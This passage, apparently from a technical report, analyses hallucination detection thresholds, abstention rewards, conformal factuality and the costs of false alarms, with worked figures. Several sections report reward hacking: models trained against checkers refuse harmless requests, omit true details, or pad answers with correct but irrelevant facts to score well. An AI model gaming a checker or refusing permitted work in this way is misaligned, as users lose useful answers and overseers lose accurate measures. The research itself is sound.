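The reward for abstaining determines how cautious the model becomes. With a reward *a* for abstaining, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three values of *a* and tested it on CRAG, one of the four question sets:

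| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and about 1 right answer per 100 questions. Raising it again removed only 3.6 wrong answers but 6.1 right ones. This roughly matches the break-even points, since the second increase makes the model decline questions it has a 50% to 75% chance of answering correctly.

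Wei and colleagues graded short answers against known correct ones. A detector without such an answer key makes more mistakes, and its false alarms raise the confidence a model needs before answering is worthwhile. If the detector catches every error but also flags a share *f* of right answers, the break-even confidence under the Kalai rule rises from *t* to *t*/(1 − *f*). With a 10% false positive rate, a threshold of 75% becomes 83%. At a threshold of 90%, even a model that is certain of its answer gains nothing on average by answering, because it gets 1 point nine times in ten and loses 9 points one time in ten. Training with that reward would teach the model to decline every question it is at all unsure about.

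Models trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit uneven rewards by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that also process images, calls this "decision hacking."

Many models, however, answer when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to say when it isn't. Pushing such models towards abstention could improve them.

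A good test has to catch both missed and unwarranted abstentions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page lists measures including abstention recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains) and abstention precision (the share of abstentions that were warranted). A model that refuses too much has high recall and low precision.

### Factuality rewards for long answers

A model that writes long answers can avoid flags by leaving out information instead of refusing. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards from VeriScore, a checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. Their basic reward is *F*/(*T* + 1), where *T* is the number of claims and *F* is the number that the checker finds supported.

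Under this reward, an extra claim raises the expected score only if its chance of passing the check is higher than the current score. If the checker supports the other six claims in the Jenner answer, the score without the milkmaid's name is 6/7, so adding the name raises the expected score only if it has more than an 86% chance of passing. After 20 supported claims, a new claim needs more than a 95% chance. The model therefore scores higher on average by leaving out a true detail that the checker often flags by mistake, however sure it is of that detail.

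In early experiments, the model also scored well by giving correct facts that didn't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The checker could support nearly all of the answer, but the user learned almost nothing about Wildes.

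The researchers therefore tried adding rewards for detail and relevance. The detail reward rises with the number of supported claims. For the relevance reward, a language model compares the answer with the original model's. In the final test, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original's. The figures show how often it judged the trained model's answer better, averaged over six sets of questions.

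| Training reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Factuality | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Factuality and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The model rewarded for factuality and detail had the best figures in the first two columns, but its answers were the least liked because it padded them with true but less relevant statements. Counting correct claims is therefore not enough to measure retained detail, since the claims also have to answer the question. Rewarding relevance solved most of this problem, but factuality was about 2 points lower than with the factuality reward alone.

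Optimizing for factuality did not reduce the number of correct claims in these final runs, but it did in a preliminary stage, where the researchers trained the model to imitate its own most factual answers. In that stage, the share of supported claims rose to 55.9%, but their number fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. No humans validated any of the results, so "supported" and "preferred" both depend on other models' ratings.

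*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar precaution, with a separate reward for readability and general quality alongside a checklist of facts. It also penalizes excessive length, which discourages padding but could also discourage useful detail if the penalty is too strong.

### What current models give up

Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers show how differently the leading models make this trade-off. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions, and its main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. At launch, only three models scored above zero, with the best at 4.8, so a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and beaten all but those three.

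By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score, 54, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version with the easiest questions removed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, but scored 46. Its score implies that it got another 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones, which is better for anyone who wants an answer only if it is at least 35% likely to be right.

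Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right. Argon was not among the top three on the main score, so it can have answered at most about 49% of questions correctly, ten points fewer than Carbon. On the older version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. That rate would be the same whether the model answered half of the questions correctly or almost none.

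The laboratories' own figures show similar choices. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, GPT-5 thinking mini declined 52% of SimpleQA questions, while the older o4-mini declined 1%. o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly but got about three quarters wrong. Anthropic moved the other way with Claude Mythos 5.1. Without access to sources, it abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

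Answers can lose detail even when the model doesn't refuse. In OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT answers, the share of wrong claims fell from 12.9% for GPT-4o to 9.6% for GPT-5's main model, but the number of correct claims per answer also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. If all the correct claims were useful, that is a 13% loss of useful information. The chart doesn't show the cause, and the shorter answers may have been easier to read.

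### When a refusal or a hedge is the better answer

Wei and colleagues argue that in fields like medicine and law, a model that answers fewer questions but abstains reliably is far more trustworthy than a more accurate one that often invents answers. The scoring rule supports this when errors carry a large penalty. Suppose a nurse asks for a child's dose of a drug, the model is 90% sure, and the hospital requires 99% confidence. At that threshold a wrong dose loses 99 points, so answering has an expected score of −9. The model should therefore decline, and the nurse should ask a pharmacist.

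But a refusal can also do harm if no pharmacist is available and the child needs the drug at once, and the rule's score of zero doesn't account for that. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a refusal loses 3, answering scores better on average above 60% confidence rather than 90%. The harm also depends on the task. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched its benchmark that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in coding, where the user can run the program to check it.

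Hedging gives readers an answer and lets them decide whether to trust it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* suggests that a model that hedges more may suit journalists better than one that always produces an answer. That holds only if the hedged answers are wrong more often than the rest. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a detector adds "I'm not certain" to 30 of them. If those 30 include 15 of the errors, half of the hedged answers are wrong but only 7% of the others, so a journalist knows which to check first. If they include only 6 of the errors, both groups are wrong 20% of the time, so the hedges don't help the journalist find errors and they cast doubt on 24 correct answers.

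A less specific answer is sometimes better than a hedge or a refusal. Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", and suggest that a model should give the most useful answer that meets the required confidence. A model that can't reliably give the day of Jenner's experiment could answer "in May 1796". However, training on false alarms can make a model just as vague about a date it could give reliably, and a reader can't tell which has happened from the answer alone. To find out, an evaluator can ask the model for the exact date many times. If it nearly always gives 14 May, the vague answer left out a date the model could have supplied.

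## How to set the threshold

Setting a threshold means choosing how many false alarms to accept for each error caught. The right number depends on how much harm false alarms and missed errors each cause, how well people handle the flags, and how common errors are.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let *p* be the probability that a statement is wrong. Let *C*_FP be the cost of a false alarm and *C*_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the statement has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, because the flag does harm only if the statement is correct. Passing it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

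*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any statement whose chance of being false is above a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. That includes a statement with an 89% chance of being true. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the same logic to banking, where refusing a large card payment can make sense even if the payment is probably legitimate. The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks also follow this rule.

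Most operators don't know these costs in dollars, but they can usually say how many flags they would check to find one error. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. The doctor's threshold is therefore 10%, which implies that the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

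Measuring costs from different starting points is an easy mistake. Elkan found it in a well-known set of loan data, whose cost table listed a cost of 1 for rejecting a good customer and 0 for rejecting a bad one. The bank's cash is the same after either rejection, so the two entries should be equal. Similarly, when a gate blocks an answer, the user has no answer, whether the blocked one was right or wrong. If "no answer" counts as zero, *C*_FP is the value of a right answer the user would have seen, and *C*_FN is the harm a wrong answer does.

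Costs also vary from one statement to another. In Elkan's banking example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment, so the threshold should be lower for large payments. A detector for medical answers could likewise have a lower threshold for statements about doses than for statements about a drug's history.

### When a person reviews each flag

A review queue needs a different rule, because the reviewer's time costs money even when the flag is right, and the reviewer may dismiss a real error. Let *R* be the cost of one review, *L* the loss avoided by correcting an error, and *c* the chance that the reviewer recognises a real error. A flag pays for itself when

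*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*, or *p* > *R* / (*cL*)

If a review costs $2 (two minutes at $60 an hour), an error that reaches a reader costs $50, and the reviewer recognises 80% of real errors, the threshold for flagging is an error probability of 2/(0.8 × 50), or 5%. If tiredness lowers the catch rate to 40%, the threshold rises to 10%, and at a catch rate of 20% it rises to 20%. Vickers and colleagues give a medical parallel, in which a more effective treatment also lowers the threshold. If a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, only patients with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack should take it. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%.

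The invented data below illustrate this for a whole queue. A detector with accurate probabilities sorts a day's 1,000 statements into six groups.

| Probability of error | Statements | Wrong | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 50% | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| 4% | 150 | 6 | 144 |
| 0.3% | 704 | 2 | 702 |

An operator can flag only the first group, the first two groups, and so on. The next table gives the net value of each choice, which is $50 for each error the reviewers correct minus $2 for each flag. Two columns assume a constant catch rate. In the last column, reviewers take the precision of the flags into account. They behave like the quick checker in the earlier signal detection model (*d′* = 2), who dismisses more real errors when most flags are false.

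| Lowest group flagged | Flags | Precision | Value at 80% catch rate | Value at 30% catch rate | Value if catch rate depends on precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10 | 80% | $300 | $100 | $362 |
| 50% | 26 | 62% | $588 | $188 | $661 |
| 20% | 66 | 36% | $828 | $228 | $785 |
| 10% | 146 | 22% | $988 | $188 | $736 |
| 4% | 296 | 13% | $928 | −$22 | $390 |

At a constant 80%, the threshold is 5%, so the operator should flag everything down to the 10% group. At 30%, the threshold is about 13%, so the 10% group is no longer worth flagging. Flagging the 4% group as well would leave the operator worse off than having no detector.

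The last column shows a drawback that the simple rule leaves out. Adding the 10% group to the queue lowers precision from 36% to 22%, which makes reviewers more likely to dismiss errors in the other groups too. It is therefore best to stop at the 20% group. Adding the 4% group would be bad even if reviews were free, because reviewers would recognise only about 19.6 of the 38 flagged errors, down from 20.6 of 32.

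These figures apply to a reviewer who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A reviewer who knows that a missed error is far worse would dismiss fewer alarms. The calculation also leaves out correct statements that reviewers wrongly change, and including them would raise the threshold further.

### The slope of the curve

Some detectors give scores that are not probabilities. The operator can still find the best operating point on the curve of recall against false positive rate. With prevalence π, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the average cost per statement is

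π(1 − *r*)*C*_FN + (1 − π)*f* *C*_FP

Lowering the threshold raises both *r* and *f*. It is worth doing as long as the gain in recall, divided by the rise in the false positive rate, exceeds

(*C*_FP / *C*_FN) × (1 − π)/π

On a smooth, concave ROC curve, the best operating point is where the slope equals the cost ratio *C*_FP/*C*_FN times the number of correct statements per wrong one. For a review queue, *C*_FP is *R*, the cost of a review, and *C*_FN is *cL* − *R*, because flagging a wrong statement saves *cL* on average but still requires a review. In the example with an 80% catch rate, the cost ratio is 2/38, or 1/19. There are 24 correct statements for each wrong one, so the required slope is 24/19, about 1.3.

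Moving from the 20% group to the 10% group raises recall by 20 percentage points and the false positive rate by 7.5 points, a slope of 2.7, which is high enough to justify the move. Adding the 4% group raises both by 15 points, and that slope of 1.0 is too low.

If the chatbot improves until only 1% of its statements are wrong, and the detector keeps the same recall and false positive rate at each score, the required slope rises to 99/19, or 5.2. The 10% group has a slope of only 2.7, so it should no longer be flagged, even though the detector and the costs haven't changed.

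The probability threshold is still 5%, but the group's true probability of error has fallen to about 2.6%. Elkan proves a formula for this correction. In its simplest form, which uses odds, a statement's new odds of being wrong are its old odds times the new ratio of wrong to correct statements, divided by the old ratio. Here the odds go from 1/9 to (1/9) × (1/99)/(1/24), or about 1 to 37. The formula holds only if nothing but the prevalence of errors has changed, so it fails if the new model also makes subtler errors.

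### Five rules, five thresholds

Many operators choose a threshold without estimating costs. Five common rules each give a different result when applied to the same 1,000 statements. The results are based on the constant 80% catch rate.

| Rule | Lowest group flagged | Errors flagged | False alarms | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review 10 flags a day | 80% | 8 | 2 | $300 |
| Highest F1 | 50% | 16 | 10 | $588 |
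| False positive rate of at most 5% | 20% | 24 | 42 | $828 |
| Highest net benefit at a 5% threshold | 10% | 32 | 114 | $988 |
| Recall of at least 90% | 4% | 38 | 258 | $928 |

F1 is twice the number of catches divided by the sum of all flags and all errors. Adding a flag with probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. The best F1 here is 0.48, which implies a threshold of 24%. Maximising F1 on these data therefore means treating a miss as about three times as bad as a false alarm, regardless of how harmful each actually is. A better detector would change that ratio.

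A fixed false positive rate keeps the number of false alarms predictable, which is useful if false alarms are the main worry. But the rule ignores how many of the flags mark real errors. The score cut-off would stay the same even if the chatbot made a tenth as many errors and hardly any flags were right.

A fixed recall target makes sense when a miss is intolerable and reviews are cheap by comparison, but the last few errors can be very expensive to find. In the example, raising recall from 80% to 95% takes 150 more reviews and corrects about five more errors. Each of those corrections costs roughly $62, while the error would have cost $50 if missed.

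With a daily budget, reviewers take the highest-scoring items until their time runs out. This suits a team that cannot grow at short notice. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a hospital simulation in which a care provider sees the two highest-risk patients each day, and the researchers subtract the provider's cost from the savings. The budget may be too small, however. With only 10 reviews a day, the next 16 would cost $32 and save $320, so the operator in the example should pay for more reviewing time. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, show how to calculate the benefit that remains under such limits, for example when an intensive care unit has only three free beds. They also consider converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Similarly, an operator with a full queue could pay for outside reviewers, but only for the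 most suspect statements.

### Decision curves

Net benefit comes from decision curve analysis, a method that medical statisticians introduced in 2006. It counts true positives and subtracts false positives at an exchange rate set by the threshold. With *n* statements and a threshold *t*,

net benefit = catches/*n* − (false alarms/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 5%, nineteen false alarms do as much harm as one catch does good. Flagging down to the 10% group catches 32 errors and raises 114 false alarms per 1,000 statements. The net benefit is 32 − 114/19 = 26, so the detector is as useful as one that catches 26 errors with no false alarms.

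A decision curve plots a detector's net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with flagging everything and flagging nothing. If a detector gives the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold, it is the one to use, and people can agree on that without agreeing on an exact cost ratio.

The curve also shows when a detector does harm. At the operating point with 95% recall, the example detector has a net benefit of 24 per 1,000 for someone with a threshold of 5%, but about −7.5 for someone with a threshold of 15%, who would be better off without the flags. Flagging everything is best only for someone with a threshold below about 0.3%, who is willing to check more than 350 statements to find one error.

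Net benefit leaves out the cost of running the detector, which may matter for methods such as semantic entropy that multiply the computing bill. Vickers and colleagues describe a correction. The operator estimates the most statements a perfect detector could process per error found and still be worth running, then subtracts one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the estimate is 500, the correction is 2 per 1,000, which lowers the example's best result from 26 to 24.

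### Conformal factuality

The rules above need an estimate of how often each score is wrong. In conformal factuality, the operator instead chooses a target, such as "90% of answers should contain no false claim", and uses a small set of labelled answers to set the cut-off. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced this approach. The method gives higher scores to claims that are more likely to be true, deletes claims that score below the cut-off, and keeps the rest of the answer.

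1. The operator collects a calibration set of questions like those users ask, has the model answer them, and splits each answer into claims.
2. People label each claim true or false. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers for each of three sets of questions themselves, after finding many errors in earlier labels by crowdworkers.
3. A program scores each claim. Their best method asked GPT-4 the same question five more times and counted how often the claim came up again.
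4. For each calibration answer, the program finds the cut-off that would just remove every false claim. This is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim.
5. It sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest. With *n* answers and a target of 1 − α, it picks the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
6. In new answers, it deletes every claim that does not score above the chosen cut-off and joins the remaining claims into a text.

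For example, suppose there are nine calibration answers. Two have no false claims, so they need no cut-off and come first in the order. In the other seven, the highest-scoring false claims have scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For a target of 80%, the cut-off is the value in position 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, which is 0.70. If a new answer has claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40, the user sees only the first two.

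The guarantee requires the new question to be drawn in the same way as the nine others. The cut-off it needs is then equally likely to fall at any of ten positions among theirs, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest. When it is, a threshold set at the eighth-lowest removes every false claim. The guarantee holds for any model and any scoring method, even a bad one.

The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, which means that their order makes no statistical difference. The labels must be right, and joining the claims must not add or change any. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over questions and calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, the measured share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each half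 was so small.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms. A poor scoring method meets the target by deleting true claims along with false ones, and an empty answer counts as fully correct. High targets also make the cut-off depend on very few calibration answers. With nine calibration answers, a 90% target uses the highest of the nine cut-offs. A 95% target would need a tenth, which doesn't exist, so the program has to delete every claim.

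### How much of an answer survives

In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, removing around half of the claims from biographies by GPT-4 raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about a quarter to about 80%. On mathematics problems, deleting about 10% of the steps raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

Later tests at higher targets were less favourable. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) applied the method to medical questions. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5 gave a short answer about age, doses and timing. A 90% target removed nearly all of it. Over the whole test, that target kept only 24% of claims. Combining four scoring methods into one score raised this to 39%.

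Cherian and colleagues also tried fixing the share of claims to keep at 70%, instead of fixing the target, and reported how likely each shortened answer was to be free of errors. The shingles answer kept almost all of its claims, with a stated probability of 63%. The probabilities were well calibrated in their test. This method seems more useful to a reader who can check the answer, but a 63% chance of being free of errors is a poor basis for acting on medical advice.

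Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested systems that search several times before they answer. With a 95% target on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need more than one document, filtering left 89% of GPT-4o mini's answers empty. Only 78% of the rest were fully supported. The share for all answers was 97% because empty answers counted as fully supported.

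The problem remains in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), which tested a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, with control over when to search again. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 65% of its unfiltered answers were fully supported. At a 95% target, only 17% of questions still received an answer, and 89% of those answers were fully supported. Per 100 questions, the filter cut answers with an unsupported claim from about 35 to 2, but it also cut fully supported answers from 65 to about 15. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, about half of the answers survived in some form.

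Two features of these experiments probably made the losses larger than necessary. Each calibration set had only 30 answers, so the 95% cut-off was the highest of the 30 scores, and one convincing false claim could set it. The score also measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved passages, which is a weak test of truth, as the earlier HaluEval results showed. On the other hand, each model checked claims from its own family, and its labelling mistakes could hide errors. All the results come from 60 questions per set.

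Better scoring helps, but it hasn't removed the trade-off between meeting a high factuality target and keeping true claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with small entailment classifiers as scorers. The classifiers did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computing, but every method kept few true claims when the factuality target was high.

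Chen and colleagues also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption. They set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality dropped sharply because the cut-off came from answers with fewer such errors. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the target but left far more answers empty. An operator would also have to know in advance how many false claims to add, and adding too few left factuality well below the target.

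Conformal factuality suits an operator who must keep false claims out, can accept many shortened or missing answers, and can label new calibration data whenever the system changes. An operator who cares about both missed false claims and false alarms still has to compare the harm each causes.

### Why thresholds go stale

A threshold of 5% works only if about 5% of statements with that score are wrong. Many detectors rank statements well but give badly calibrated scores. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, yet a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told 4% and would probably refuse a biopsy. An operator can avoid this by grouping labelled statements by score and measuring what fraction of each group is wrong. For classifiers with extreme scores, Elkan similarly recommends finding by experiment the score that corresponds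 to the desired probability.

Changing the language model can upset the calibration even if the detector stays the same. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) asked four small models each factual question three times and sorted the wrong answers by whether the model mostly repeated the same one. Repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of wrong answers, depending on the model and the questions. A detector that looks for disagreement between samples was close to useless on repeated errors (AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55) but good on the others (0.80 to 0.96). Part of this difference is true by definition, since agreement between samples also defined the two groups, but a smaller difference remained when they measured the variation between samples in other ways.

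Suppose a detector flags 20% of repeated errors and 80% of the others. Its recall would be about 70% if 16% of errors were repeated, but 34% if 77% were. Replacing one model with another could therefore halve recall without warning, and the operator might even mistake the drop in flags for an improvement.

A changed prompt can have a similar effect. If the operator tells the chatbot to explain medical terms in plain words, its answers will contain more paraphrases, and a literal checker will raise more false alarms at the same threshold. Changes to the document database or to the program that splits answers into claims also alter the detector's input. As the earlier calculation showed, a change in prevalence moves the best operating point even if nothing else changes.

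### A routine for checking the threshold

An operator can estimate precision by checking a random sample of flagged statements. To find misses, people also have to read statements the detector did not flag. The people labeling the samples should not know which statements the detector flagged, because knowing could bias their labels.

In the example, flagging down to the 10% group produces 2,920 flags and leaves 17,080 statements unflagged over 20 working days. The operator has people check 300 of the flagged statements and 1,000 of the unflagged ones. They find 66 errors in the flagged sample and 9 in the unflagged sample.

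- Precision is 66/300, or 22%, which implies about 642 errors among all the flags.
- The miss rate is 9/1,000, which implies about 154 errors among the unflagged statements.
- Recall is 642/(642 + 154), or about 81%.

Pooling the samples without weighting them would overstate recall at 66/75, or 88%. The operator checked about one flag in 10 but only one unflagged statement in 17, so each error found among the unflagged statements represents more errors. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes the same point about medical studies that deliberately include extra patients with the disease.

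The estimate of recall is rough because it is based on nine errors. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.4% to 1.7%, so recall could be between about 69% and 90%. A smaller sample can be misleading even if it contains no errors. If reviewers find none in 300 unflagged statements, the miss rate could still be 1%, or about 170 missed errors in the month.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps find misses. In the example, the 4% group contains only 18% of the unflagged statements but three quarters of the misses. The operator must weight the groups to correct for the uneven sampling, and should still check some low-scoring statements because they may include errors that the model repeats confidently.

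Labeling the two samples takes about 43 hours at two minutes per item. That is a lot for a small operator, who could spread the work over several months but would then notice changes later. The samples measure how well the detector works, and planting known errors in the queue, as described earlier, measures the reviewers' catch rate *c*. The operator needs both measurements to recalculate the threshold.

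Besides scheduled checks, a team should label a fresh sample whenever the model, prompt, database or detector changes, before using the old threshold again. Chen and colleagues' test with GPT-4 claims suggests that labels on the old model's answers are a poor substitute.

Automatic monitors can watch for gradual changes between samples, but they raise false alarms too. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five such monitors on 30 simulated days of census data in which nothing had changed. The population stability index, common in banking, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day and on 29 days with 100 records. With 200 records, it raised fewer than two alarms on average, and with 300 or more it raised none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, raised fewer than one alarm in 30 days at every sample size and also detected large changes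 well. Another monitor raised few false alarms but missed almost every real change.

These monitors detect changes in the incoming data without measuring whether the detector has become worse. Their alarms are a good reason to label a new sample, but not to move the threshold automatically.

### Who bears the cost

In practice, the operator chooses the threshold, but users and people whose writing is checked bear much of the harm from errors. The discussion so far has assumed a single decision-maker who bears all of it. Vendors who supply default thresholds know even less than operators about how much harm an error does in a given setting.

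An operator has reason to block too many answers, because a wrong answer can bring complaints and bad publicity, while a user may never learn that a right answer was withheld. Suppose each wrong answer costs the operator $50 and each withheld right answer costs it 50 cents. The operator then does best by blocking any answer with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. If a right answer is worth $5 to the user and a wrong one does $25 of harm, the user's best threshold is about 17%.

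If each of the 1,000 statements in the example is a separate answer, the operator's threshold withholds 258 right answers and the user's threshold withholds 42. The operator's threshold stops 14 more wrong answers, which saves users $350, but withholding the 216 extra right answers costs them $1,080.

When the operator pays for human review, it has the opposite incentive, to flag too little. If an error costs readers $50 but costs the operator only $10, the operator's threshold rises from 5% to 25%. Reviewers then see 26 flags a day instead of 146 and correct half as many errors. The same company could therefore be too strict with a gate and too lenient with a review queue, while calculating its own costs correctly in both cases.

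For a tool that checks other people's documents, the harm from a false alarm should include the time an author spends proving that a statement is correct and any damage to the author's reputation, even though neither appears in the operator's budget.

The best threshold also varies between users. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with school-age children, who wants to find any dangerous cancer early, with an older patient who would rather avoid a biopsy. A chatbot could let each user choose how cautious it should be, at least where a wrong choice would harm only that user.

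A threshold that is right on average may still work badly for some users. Cherian and colleagues found that filtered biographies were less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. They propose calibrating so that the stated probability holds within each chosen group, such as each medical field, as well as overall. Mittal and Mittal warn that switching detectors can change which kinds of question go unanswered, even if the share of questions answered stays the same. Operators can detect such shifts by breaking down false alarms and misses by topic and type of user, although each group then needs its own labelled sample.

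## False alarms in medicine

Some of the most detailed figures on the burden of false alarms come from software that proofreads radiology reports. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of such a program on 1,000 hospital reports of X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans. The simplest version raised 179 false alarms. A three-pass version raised 74 and found slightly more real errors.

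Doctors wrote these reports, so the errors were human slips, such as "left" for "right", not hallucinations. The formula for precision still applies, since it does not depend on who made the errors, but recall and the false positive rate may differ on AI-written text. A fluent hallucination may be harder to spot than a slip in dictation, so anyone who uses such a program on AI-written text has to measure both rates again.

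### Three passes over a report

The simplest version gives the whole report to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and asks it in a single prompt to find errors and discard its false alarms. Many of its false alarms involved text outside the findings. It flagged one report because the header and the body gave different dates for an earlier scan, but the radiologist had compared the new scan with two earlier ones.

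In the second version, GPT-4.1-nano first removes the headers, patient history and technical notes, so o3 receives only the findings and the conclusion. GPT-4.1-nano costs about a hundredth as much per token as o3. This version still compares sentences too literally. In one report, the chest section described the "great vessels" as normal and the abdomen section described a compressed vein. The program reported a contradiction, although the two sections covered different parts of the body.

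The third version splits o3's work into two prompts. In the first, o3 lists possible errors, and in the second, it re-examines each one in the context of the report and drops those that are acceptable in normal practice. This version correctly dropped the alarm about the vein.

| | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real errors found | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| False alarms | 179 | 151 | 74 |
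| Precision | 6.3% | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Model cost per 1,000 reports | $9.72 | $6.85 | $5.57 |

The false positive rate fell from about 18% to 7.5%. The three-pass version found every error that the simpler versions found and one or two more, which is too few to show that its recall is better. Each version's recall is unknown because the reviewers read only the flagged reports.

Even with three passes, there were about five false alarms for each real error. The reviewers used a strict standard, which lowers the precision. They counted a flag as false if it marked only a typing mistake or if they would have needed the scan to confirm the error. The scribe audit showed that a different standard can change such figures a great deal.

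Kim and colleagues sorted 30 of the remaining false alarms by cause. In 16, the program had flagged acceptable wording in favor of another term. In 13, it had flagged a contradiction without enough support, and in one, the cleaning pass had created the discrepancy. Alarms about wording made up a larger share than with one pass (53% against 40%), but if the samples are typical, their number fell from about 72 to 39.

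The improvement depends on the model and the reports. When the team replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini, precision fell to 8.1%. On 300 already cleaned chest X-ray reports, adding the cleaning pass raised false alarms from 22 to 41, and the third pass then reduced them to 17.

### What the reviews cost

Kim and colleagues valued a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute, based on median American pay. For 1,000 reports, the table shows the model cost plus the cost of reviewing every flag.

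| Review time per flag | One pass | Three passes | Saving | Cost per error found, one pass | Cost per error found, three passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | $465 | $214 | $251 | $39 | $15 |
| 60 seconds | $920 | $423 | $497 | $77 | $30 |
| 120 seconds | $1,828 | $839 | $989 | $152 | $60 |

Radiologists' time accounts for at least 97% of every total. The third pass also reduces the model cost by about $4, because o3 reads shorter reports and re-examines only those with a possible error. Nearly all of the benefit, though, comes from radiologists having fewer flags to read.

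The estimate assumes that every flag takes equally long to review. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the flags left after three passes may take longer, since most of the easy ones are gone. If each of those flags took two minutes and each one-pass flag took one minute, the saving would shrink from $497 to $81. The estimate also leaves out installation and maintenance costs.

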